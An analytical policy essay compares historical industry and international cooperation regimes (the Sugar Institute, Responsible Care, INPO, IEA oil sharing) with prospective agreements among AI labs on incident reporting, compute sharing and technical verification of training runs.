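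Despite the leniency, the Institute partly succeeded. The gap between the price of refined sugar and the cost of the raw sugar in it grew by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, and the refiners' markup as a share of the price more than doubled. Outsiders also benefited, as imported refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of American consumption to 6 percent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 percent by 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers. In 1936 the Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's practices, which is a warning to labs that plan to exchange commercial information.

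One refiner concluded that it could not trust its sales department to enforce delivery dates on its own customers, so it created a separate department to do it. This arrangement is worth copying, because a lab has the same reason not to let a team handle reports of incidents that the team's own product caused.

### A chemical industry program without penalties

In October 1989, American chemical companies adopted a program with a better purpose but much weaker checks. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe,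 untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Public opinion may well push AI companies toward similar codes.

The program, Responsible Care, consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but let each company choose its own target. Once a year, every member assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the Chemical Manufacturers Association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the end of the 1990s it had expelled nobody for this.

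King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because federal law already required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they calculated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

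Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to belong, as were large and well-known companies. King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike to outsiders. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this attraction for poor performers among the main problems of self-regulation, along with members that shirk and nonmembers that still benefit from the better reputation.

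Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference is modest, about a ninth of the ordinary variation in yearly improvement between companies. It is no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compare each company only with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. They therefore call the finding that members did worse "weakly supported."

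A second comparison looks at total emissions before and after the program began. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. This gap remains significant even when each company is compared with itself over time. Members may have reported more carefully, or may already have made the easy reductions. Still, nothing in the data suggests that the program made its members cleaner. Later estimates for individual plants between 1988 and 2001 put the toxicity-weighted pollution of members' plants 15.9 percent above that of comparable non-member plants.

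The labs' first reporting promises will probably resemble this program, with a common text, a yearly self-assessment and no penalty. King and Lenox could not have discovered that the program wasn't working if someone else had not been measuring the same thing since before it started. No equivalent public record exists for labs' internal training practice.

### What the nuclear inspectors had behind them

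American electric utilities faced a similar loss of trust after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every utility with a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, takes its title from the utilities' belief that a second serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power for all of them. They also depended on each other financially, because federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute when damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance.

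INPO sends teams to each plant every year or two. The teams include engineers from other utilities, who watch the staff at work, interview them and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them to all the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership for coverage and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

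INPO's inspectors can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Even if INPO rarely takes this step, a utility that ignores its findings has to consider that it might.

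The best-known test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. Early in 1988 its president sent the utility's leadership a scathing letter about the company's management, and the top two executives soon left. The episode counts both for and against the system, because peer criticism failed on its own but helped to remove the people responsible once the regulator had acted.

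Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. But all the utilities belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its rules during the same years. The evidence that INPO worked therefore comes from a weaker research design than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

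| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a member | The member itself | Visiting teams with staff from other utilities |
| What they assess | Whether management practices are in place | How people run the plant |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | The utility, its peers and the insurer |
| What follows a bad result | Encouragement and offers of help | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possibly the NRC |
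| Competition among members | Ordinary | Limited, because states regulated prices |

The two cases differ in so many ways that they can't show on their own which difference made peer reporting effective. Responsible Care later changed one of these differences by introducing outside verification. A spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a security program that outsiders would verify. From 2005, all members needed certification from an independent auditor.

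Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have helped some plants, but these results count strongly against the idea that an outside auditor is enough to make a reporting program work.

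Part of the explanation is probably that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can document its procedures perfectly while emitting as much as before. An INPO team, by contrast, can see an operator fall asleep. The consequences of a bad evaluation probably matter more. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programs discipline members through outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial evaluation "appears to be a second necessary attribute." INPO had both, because its inspectors learned how a plant really ran and could tell an insurer and a regulator with the power to penalize the owner.

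Low competition remains an alternative explanation. Utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an Ohio utility lost no customers when its engineer explained a better procedure to a plant in Georgia. AI labs compete directly, and neither case shows whether INPO would have worked among direct competitors.

### Promises the parties would have kept anyway

All these studies treat compliance as a sign that a rule works. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed that inference in 1996. Lawyers and political scientists of the "managerial" school had pointed out that states keep most of their treaties without the threat of punishment, and that many breaches result from unclear wording or a lack of means to comply. They concluded that enforcement matters less than realists think. Downs and his colleagues replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They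 measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done otherwise, and argued that deeper agreements need more enforcement.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose two labs each slow down by an amount *x*. This costs a lab *x*² in lost business and gives its partner a benefit of 4*x*, so each gains 4*x* − *x*² if both keep the bargain. A lab that cheats saves *x*². Putting these values into the earlier condition for honesty gives

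*q* ≥ [(1 − *d*)/*d*] × *x*/(4 − *x*).

The best agreement for both labs is *x* = 2, which gives each a gain of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, it needs a detection rate of at least 0.11. At half that depth (*x* = 1), each lab still gains 3, and a detection rate of 0.04 is enough. Labs with poor monitoring therefore have good reason to choose the shallower agreement, and they may keep it perfectly. We would learn very little from their record about whether they could keep the deeper one.

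An agreement may also lack formal penalties because its parties expect informal ones. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that Downs and his colleagues found this in some arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The agreements had no enforcement provisions, but each side expected a dramatic violation to bring punishment.

The best-known dispute over this objection concerns the IMF. Members that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Article XIV lets members put off accepting this obligation indefinitely and keep their existing restrictions in the meantime. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions. They were also more likely to comply when their neighbors did, which she took as a sign that they cared about their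 reputation with investors and other governments.

Jana von Stein responded in 2005 that the treaty article mainly screens governments. IMF staff discouraged countries from accepting the obligation until they had removed their restrictions and looked able to do without them. Such a country will probably keep payments free for a while whether or not it signs. Von Stein used a statistical model that accounts for unobserved reasons to sign, such as a government's determination to reform, and found that little of the treaty's apparent effect remained.

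Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year. They paired country-years in which governments had accepted the obligation with similar ones in which they had not, and still found that the treaty had an effect. Matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as political determination. Von Stein's model can in principle correct for them, but only if its assumptions about how they are distributed are right. The exchange established that simply comparing signatories with everyone else exaggerates the treaty's effect, but it left the size of that effect uncertain.

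Screening can still be useful. If only governments able to keep payments free accept Article VIII, investors learn something from a country's acceptance that they could not easily have learned otherwise, much as a buyer learns from a dealer's guarantee which used car is sound. This works because IMF staff examine the country first. A pledge that any lab can sign without being examined doesn't separate the labs that can keep it from those that can't.

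Responsible Care had the opposite selection effect, since dirty companies were more likely to join. Comparing members' pollution with non-members' would have made the program look worse than it was, so King and Lenox compared rates of improvement. In *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Mitchell argues more generally that we can't rank agreements by their results without first considering how hard the problems they addressed were.

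The objection is weakest against the tanker rules. Selection can't easily explain why the same countries followed one part of a treaty and neglected another, and a rule that costs $5 million per ship isn't shallow. But owners who broke it risked having their ships detained, so the case supports Downs and his colleagues on the need for enforcement. It counts only against the stronger claim that states never comply with anything demanding.

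Recording what each AI lab does before it signs an agreement is the practical way to measure the agreement's effect. Suppose six labs promise to report serious incidents within three days, and all of them comply. If five were already doing so, the agreement changed the conduct of only one. Without a record from before the agreement, an outsider would credit it with all six labs' compliance.

### Keohane's conditions applied to lab reporting

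The tanker case is a strong argument for attaching rules to things an inspector can see. Chips are the obvious candidates in AI, but the same chip can run a safety test or a forbidden training run, whereas a segregated ballast tank keeps oil and seawater apart whatever the captain intends. A closer equivalent to the tank would be a tamper-resistant log that records every large computation in a data center. An inspector could check that the lab had installed the log, but would find it harder to check that no computation bypassed it.

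The refiners' method suits reporting better. Labs could agree on what counts as an incident, when the time allowed for reporting it begins, and which figures a safety report must include, so that omissions are easy to spot. They would lose some freedom to report in ways that suit their own systems, as the refiners gave up cheap barges. Their rules would also go out of date much faster. Sugar refining hardly changed while the Institute existed, yet its members still needed weekly meetings to keep up with new ways of cheating.

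A secret discount is also easier to detect than a secret training method, because the customer who receives it has an invoice and may show it to another refiner to get a bigger discount. A training method involves no such customer, and the only people who know about it are employees and perhaps a cloud provider. Protection for employees who speak up would therefore have to partly replace the invoices that helped expose discounts in the sugar trade.

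Some of these witnesses will talk only in confidence. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, show that governments often know about others' violations but stay silent because speaking would expose intelligence sources or commercial secrets. They argue that international organizations can ease this problem by keeping such information confidential. The Sugar Institute and INPO both worked partly this way. The Institute collected figures from each refiner and gave back only industry totals, and INPO has never published its grades. AI labs would probably tell a body that kept their reports confidential more than they would tell the public, but outsiders would have to trust that body's account of what the labs reported.

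Half a dozen frontier labs are closer in number to the fourteen refiners than to the 160 companies in Responsible Care, and each could reasonably fear that a disaster at one lab would bring strict regulation on all. But unlike reactor owners, they don't share the bill for one another's accidents. A common insurance fund with premiums that depend on inspections would give them a financial reason to care about a rival's safety practice. The fund would have to be large enough to cover a serious accident, and no fund could cover the worst accidents people fear from AI.

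Sugar refiners could answer late deliveries with late deliveries of their own and return to the rule a week later. If AI labs responded to a missing incident report by no longer filing their own, everyone would know less about what was going wrong. They would do better to deny the offender something else, such as access to shared computing power or to the other labs' reports.

The four cases differ most from frontier AI on the condition of **a valued future**. A lab might expect to win its industry outright by cheating once, which none of the companies in these cases could expect. Tankers sail for decades and a utility can't move its reactor, so their owners had reason to care about the future. A sugar refiner that gave secret discounts for a year sold more sugar that year, but gained nothing that would have let it ignore the other thirteen refiners afterward.

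## Oil sharing in the 1970s compared with compute sharing among labs

Keohane devotes a chapter of *After Hegemony* to testing his theory on the oil-sharing regime that oil-importing countries created. This regime resembles a compute pool more closely than the tanker or sugar rules do, because it dealt with a scarce input that all its members needed. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, these countries had competed with one another for whatever oil was on sale. In November 1974, sixteen of them signed a treaty that created the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris. They promised to hold reserves, cut consumption together and send oil to any member that ran short.

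### How the members would divide a shortage

The treaty is still in force in amended form, as the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018). It originally required each member to hold enough emergency reserves to last 60 days without net imports, and the members later raised this to 90 days. Oil in tanks and the ability to switch to other fuels or start up idle wells all count toward the requirement.

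If the group's supplies fall by at least 7 percent of its normal consumption, every member must cut its own consumption by 7 percent. If they fall by at least 12 percent, every member must cut by 10 percent. Reserves cover the rest of the gap, and members that lost less oil send some to those that lost more. Suppose two countries, A and B, each consume 100 units a day. A imports all its oil, B imports half, and A alone loses 20 units in a crisis.

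| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil available after the loss | 80 | 100 |
| Consumption allowed after the 7 percent cut | 93 | 93 |
| Required draw on reserves | 4 | 2 |
| Supply right (allowed consumption minus reserve draw) | 89 | 91 |
| Transfer | Receives 9 | Gives 9 |

The two countries may consume 186 units but have only 180, so they must draw the other 6 from their reserves. A imports twice as much as B, so its reserve obligation is twice as large and it supplies 4 of the 6. Each country's supply right is the amount it may take from current supplies. A has 9 units less than its supply right and B has 9 more, so B sends A 9 units.

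This formula leaves little room for abuse. It uses the reserves a country should hold, so a government that let its reserves run down can't claim more from its partners. A country that cuts consumption by more than 7 percent keeps the extra oil it saves. When only one country loses oil, it bears a loss of 7 percent of its consumption before the others make up the rest.

The founders also made the system hard to block. IEA staff decide whether a shortage has reached the threshold. A committee and the governing board then have at most eight days to review the finding, and sharing goes ahead unless a special majority votes against it. Scott, who was the agency's legal adviser, writes in *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies* that the members gave up the vetoes that had threatened to block joint action in 1973 and 1974. The members also tested the allocation system in Paris from 4 October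 to 18 November 1976, according to *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program*.

### 1979: a shortage below the threshold

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. The oil supply of the International Energy Agency's members fell by about half of the 7 percent needed to trigger the sharing system, so the rules they had rehearsed did not apply. In March 1979 the agency's governing board agreed instead that members would reduce their demand by two million barrels a day, about 5 percent of their consumption.

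In its official history, the IEA says this decision had two weaknesses. It wasn't legally binding, and it set a target for the group without giving any country a share. Without national shares, no government could tell which of its partners had fallen short, so the decision fails Keohane's test that others must be able to identify a violation.

Meanwhile, buyers who expected worse to come filled their tanks. According to Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets*, this panic buying more than doubled the shortage. Japanese buyers turned to the spot market, where oil sells by the cargo at the day's price. Some exporters broke their long-term contracts to sell there too, according to *The Iranian Revolution and panic in the West*. By October, oil cost twice as much as in January.

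The regime should have been able to calm buyers, because it had good information. Joachim Koenig, who coordinated emergency allocation at the IEA, received confidential monthly reports from the 33 largest oil companies. *A Crisis of Oil Information* (Donovan, 1981) describes internal papers showing that Koenig later called 1979 a "crisis of information." The shortfall that year never reached 5 percent, but it felt as severe as the 8 percent cut of 1973–74. Governments underestimated how quickly companies could rebuild their stocks of heating oil and pressed them to do so, which made gasoline scarcer and pushed up prices.

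IEA staff had noticed this early. On 28 March they wrote in a confidential analysis that oil was reaching the importing countries but seemed to be "sticking in the distribution system." Yet in May the agency's ministers declared a shortfall of two million barrels a day, and the US government gave Congress the same figure. Oil executives dismissed Koenig's report as hindsight, and the turmoil in Iran had given them a real reason to hold extra stocks. Even so, the episode is awkward for Keohane's theory, because the regime collected the information buyers needed but its members didn't act on it.

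Some of the information was also missing. Texaco withheld its supply forecasts until May, citing antitrust law. At a meeting that month, company representatives walked out when the discussion turned to prices. Congress had given American oil companies antitrust protection only for the emergency sharing system (Federal Register, 1998), which helps explain their caution. That protection was of doubtful use in a shortage too small to start the system.

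In May, after losing more than 7 percent of its oil supply, Sweden formally asked for help under the rules for a single country in trouble. Sharing starts almost automatically once the staff find that a country has crossed the threshold. Without that finding, the country needs a majority on the governing board, and Sweden had too little support there. Koenig telephoned the oil companies instead.

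In the IEA's account, several companies then offered to consider helping, and the causes of the shortage eased. Koenig's contacts got executives on the telephone, but Donovan's documents suggest that Sweden had to accept a higher price to get the oil. Exxon and Gulf declined to send enough until Sweden relaxed its price controls, and Sweden's energy minister, Carl Tham, recalled the agency's advice as "If you just increase your prices, you can buy oil."

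### 1980: more oil lost, less panic

In December 1979 the members tightened their promises by each accepting a ceiling on oil imports for 1980. The ceiling for the United States was 8.9 million barrels a day. The governing board reviewed the results every quarter. Scott reports that the agency had no formal sanctions and relied on these reviews, visits to member countries and almost daily meetings among senior officials. In May 1980, as the outlook for supplies worsened, ministers agreed that the group's imports in 1985 should be about four million barrels a day below the existing goal of 24.6 million.

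War between Iraq and Iran broke out that autumn and removed another four million barrels a day from the market. The loss was still too small to start the sharing system, but this time members agreed within weeks to draw on their stocks and to discourage companies from "abnormal purchases on the spot market." Spot prices still rose by about a third, to around $40 a barrel. In December ministers agreed to let stocks fall below the 90-day level and asked the agency's staff to find help for countries that ran short. The worst was over by January 1981.

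We can't credit the regime with the whole difference between the two years. The IEA quotes a study by Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, who thought companies would probably have drawn down their stocks without being asked. Business was slack, interest rates made it expensive to hold oil, and storage was unusually full, partly because customers remembered the shortage of 1979. But Badger and Belgrave also thought governments did much to end the crisis by not bidding against each other and by showing they were ready to release reserves.

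Keohane (1982) concludes in *International agencies and the art of the possible* that the IEA mattered in these two years because its staff brought governments and companies together to bargain informally, although it used neither its emergency powers nor new rules. He writes that such organizations "can contribute, at the margin, to increased cooperation." Gottlieb, in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*, judges the same history a failure because the Western countries never rebuilt an oil regime that could counter the exporters. Gottlieb holds the importers to a higher standard than Keohane does, so the two judgments can both be correct.

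The members learned from 1979. In 1984 they adopted a procedure that lets them respond to shortages of any size, and their plan for the Gulf crisis of January 1991 assigned each country a specific contribution. A sharing arrangement among labs that relies on a single numerical threshold can likewise sit idle while most of the damage occurs below that threshold.

### How labs share compute

Labs mostly share compute by renting it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build their own AI models, sell computing power to competing labs, and own stakes in some of those labs. In autumn 2025, the companies announced four large contracts of this kind in less than four weeks.

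| Customer | Host | Announced size | Other ties at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | Up to one million of Google's AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars | Google owned part of Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic |
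| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud services | Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

Public research clouds are tiny by comparison. When the pilot of the National AI Research Resource opened in January 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The two pledges together equal one six-hundredth of Anthropic's contract with Microsoft. Researchers have to describe their project when they apply, so the hosts know what each user says the compute is for.

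Labs could also pool compute specifically for safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that shared infrastructure would speed up testing, help smaller labs, and stop labs from neglecting safety because they are short of processors. No frontier labs are known to have created such a pool. The nearest precedent is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the two labs used only models already on sale, perhaps because they feared that regulators would object to anything more.

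In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more ambitious plan, a joint international laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would know what their shared computers were doing because their own staff would run them. But governments would also have to stop everyone else from building such systems, so the plan would need a working regime before the shared computers could do much good.

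The IEA's research program grew in smaller steps. By 1980 it had about 50 cooperative projects with total spending of more than $1.6 billion, and each country joined only the ones it wanted. Labs could begin the same way, with a shared cluster for one kind of safety test.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise of help between labs. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter doesn't mention compute, but a lab that stopped competing would have a great deal to spare.

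Like the oil treaty, the promise has a trigger. A typical condition in the charter is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Felstead objects that the charter has no criteria for which projects count as safety-conscious and no measure of closeness to AGI. OpenAI would settle the terms case by case.

OpenAI's promise differs greatly from the oil rules. IEA staff calculate a percentage from data that companies must supply, and a formula then determines who owes how much oil to whom. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, at the moment when it had the most to lose by helping. Rivals would also struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken its word, since it could always say that it put their chances at 40 percent. The promise might work better if OpenAI named an outside panel to decide whether a rival qualified and said in advance how much compute it would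 provide. But even the oil formula didn't help Sweden when its partners were unwilling to use it.

### What a host can see, and what it can withhold

A compute host already tracks how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them, so monitoring the quantity takes almost no extra work. The host can also cut off service within minutes, whereas the IEA could do little to a member that kept buying on the spot market.

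However, the host may not know what the computation is for, and technical ways of finding out are still immature. Billing data can help a host check an accusation about a customer, but someone else may have to make the accusation first. In 2025, for example, the Guardian reported that a unit of Israel's military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said that it then reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's data, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and switched off some of the unit's services.

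How well the threat of exclusion deters misuse also depends on how easily the borrower could replace the lost compute. Under the earlier condition for honesty, with a discount factor of 0.9 per month and a 30 percent chance of detection, permanent exclusion deters any misuse worth up to 2.7 months of access to the pool. If the borrower could replace the compute elsewhere at an extra cost of only a fifth of its value, exclusion would hurt a fifth as much and deter only misuse worth up to about half a month of access.

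Exclusion from compute sharing is a strong penalty only when chips are scarce. It is weakest against the richest labs, whose training runs matter most, because they can contract for compute elsewhere. A small lab or a university group would have much more to lose.

When a host competes with its customers, others may also doubt its motives for cutting one off. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's API access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken the terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This case involved access to models rather than compute, but a compute pool could likewise suspend a lab's general access while keeping its safety tests running. A neutral operator would be better placed to make that decision than a competitor that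 gains from it.

### Who gains leverage

Sharing compute gives power to whoever owns the chips, even if the owner has no formal say in how the customer runs its business. According to court filings that became public in March 2025, Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and had no voting rights or board seats. But a lab that plans its next training run around a million of Google's chips can't easily ignore Google's wishes. Google can probably also tell from usage records when its rival starts a very large computation, unless their contract keeps that information from the people who develop Google's own models.

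Labs reduce this dependence by using several hosts. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business in their October 2025 agreement. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Using several hosts protects both labs from pressure by a single host, but it also makes compute less useful for enforcing a safety agreement. The hosts would have to agree to exclude a lab that broke the rules, which would raise antitrust questions.

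Hosts also depend on their customers, so a company that has built data centers for a $30 billion contract will be reluctant to cut off the lab that pays for them. The oil companies behaved similarly in 1979, when they listened politely to Koenig but put profits first.

### Could sharing speed up the race?

A compute pool for safety work can increase the compute that labs spend on making models more capable, even if everyone follows its rules. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for safety tests and 80 for training. The pool lends it 15 more units, and the lab uses them all for safety tests, as it promised. It then moves 15 of its own units from testing to training. Its safety work remains at 20 units, while its training rises from 80 to 95. Inspecting every computation in the pool would reveal no violation.

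The pool could guard against this by lending only to labs that keep up their earlier level of safety work. But the pool would then have to check how each lab divides its own compute, which is internal training practice and much harder to observe. A compute pool therefore can't replace a reporting arrangement, because without reporting nobody would know whether the loans led to additional safety work.

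Lending compute to lagging labs could increase the monitoring that a pause requires. In Gan's model of a pause, closely matched rivals need the most monitoring because a cheater can catch up fastest. A pool that helped smaller labs train larger models would create more such rivals. OpenAI's promise would have the opposite effect, since it would remove one competitor and strengthen the leader. That might slow a race between two labs, but a third lab, or a government that distrusted the leader, could respond by speeding up.

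Sharing results instead of raw compute carries less of this risk. If a common body runs the safety tests and sends labs only the findings, a lab never controls the extra processors, so it can't secretly use them to train a model. It can still cut its own testing, so the problem of substitution remains.

### Contracts as a substitute for a regime

Commercial contracts already do part of what Keohane expects from regimes. They set quantities and prices and give the parties reasons to deal with each other for years, and courts can enforce them. Both sides can see from metered usage whether the host has delivered. A separate regime just to move compute between American labs would add little.

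The contracts between labs and their compute hosts weren't designed to make labs careful about risks to others. A host earns more when its customers train more, and a lab that pays its bills has met its contract even if it hides an incident. Hosts could add duties to others as a condition of service, such as reporting serious incidents. But a host that did this alone would risk losing business to its competitors, so the hosts would need to adopt a common clause. That would again require cooperation, this time among three or four large hosts instead of half a dozen labs.

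Contracts are also least dependable in the kind of emergency that oil importers created the IEA to handle. Some exporters broke theirs in 1979, when the spot price rose far above the contract price. American cloud companies would face lawsuits if they did the same, but a court can't supply chips that a factory failed to deliver, and a judgment might come years after the shortage.

An emergency plan for compute couldn't rely on reserves, as the oil plan did, because unused computing time can't be stored and idle chips soon become outdated. Labs could instead agree in advance which work they would suspend, much as IEA members keep plans for cutting consumption. If a shared safety problem needed urgent tests, each lab might release 5 percent of its chips for two weeks, and hosts could check the quantity on their meters. The labs would still have to decide who may declare an emergency, and the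 oil importers' experience with Sweden suggests they should do so before anyone needs help.

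## Technical studies of what outsiders can verify about AI training

A cloud company can count the chips a lab rents, but the lab's partners in an agreement also want to know how it uses them. Researchers have worked on how to verify this mostly since 2023, usually with rival governments in mind, and some facts are far easier to check than others.

| What partners want to know | Access an inspector needs | State of the methods |
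|---|---|---|
| How many chips a lab has, and where | Sales records, satellite images, site visits | Workable for large sites |
| How much compute it used | Power readings or chip logs | Meters exist, but rivals would need tamper-proof ones |
| Whether chips are training a model or serving users | Power and network readings, and briefly the code | Doubtful against a determined government |
| Whether a declared run took place as described | Chip logs, stored records, a trusted set of computers | Early versions exist, and researchers have fooled them |
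| Which methods and data it used | Code and data | On paper |
| Whether it ran its safety tests honestly | The model itself | Partly possible by repeating the tests |
| How much of the research AI does | Internal records and staff | Tried at Anthropic in 2026, with disputed results |

### Finding the chips and adding up their work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that depends on finding chips. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². These limits are well below what frontier labs use today. Any cluster with more computing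 capacity than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that a single company, ASML, makes a critical machine for producing them. Inspectors could therefore start counting at the factory and follow each chip to its owner. Outsiders already make useful estimates without inspection rights. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing capacity of two million H100s.

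Finding chips that someone has already bought and hidden is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100s from their size and electricity demand. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The clusters that are hardest to find are currently too slow for the largest training runs. At the speed they assume, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about four months on 10,000 H100s and more than three years on 1,000.

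Inspectors who know where a lab's chips are can estimate how much computing the chips do from the electricity they draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could use such estimates to check a lab's reports. The lab would declare every large computation, inspectors would repeat parts of some of them to check the declarations, and the declared work would have to add up to the total estimated from the power readings.

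The amount of computation that a lab's declarations leave unexplained determines how large a training run it could hide. Suppose a data center with 100,000 H100s declares computations that account for 92 percent of its estimated work in a month. The other 8 percent may be waste or measurement error, but it comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times the treaty's limit. This method also requires estimating how efficiently the cluster could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

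Power sensors are one of six "layers" in the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues. Another layer consists of security features inside the chips, and a third consists of devices that read the data passing between chips. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If layers fail independently, three that each miss 40 percent of violations would together miss only 6.4 percent. But one compromised supplier or one loyal group of engineers might defeat two layers at once. Baker and colleagues say that the hardware layers "will likely be circumventable" without substantial further research, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

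### Training a model or serving users

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, which engineers call inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes telling the two apart from the outside with a program that classifies the work using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. It recommends that inspectors first get temporary access to the code at some sites to learn what each type of work looks like there, and then apply the program elsewhere.

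A government might disguise its training where a company trying to keep its costs down might not, because in one example the disguise would only double the time or the number of chips needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that it is unclear whether such verification programs would work between countries.

Scher and colleagues suggest making training physically difficult instead. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve users, so slow cables between them would permit serving but prevent large training runs. This comes closer to the segregated ballast tanks on oil tankers than any log or sensor does, because an inspector can look at the cables without having to interpret anything. But slow cables would suit only data centers that have given up training, and no frontier lab wants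 to do that. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving, because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, as it does for customers.

If no method gives enough assurance, the treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

### Checking a declared training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that much of the later work on training runs builds on. The scheme assumes that a developer will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

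At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each one. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat only a few short stretches. If the transcript is genuine, training from one saved copy should reproduce the next, apart from small differences due to hardware noise.

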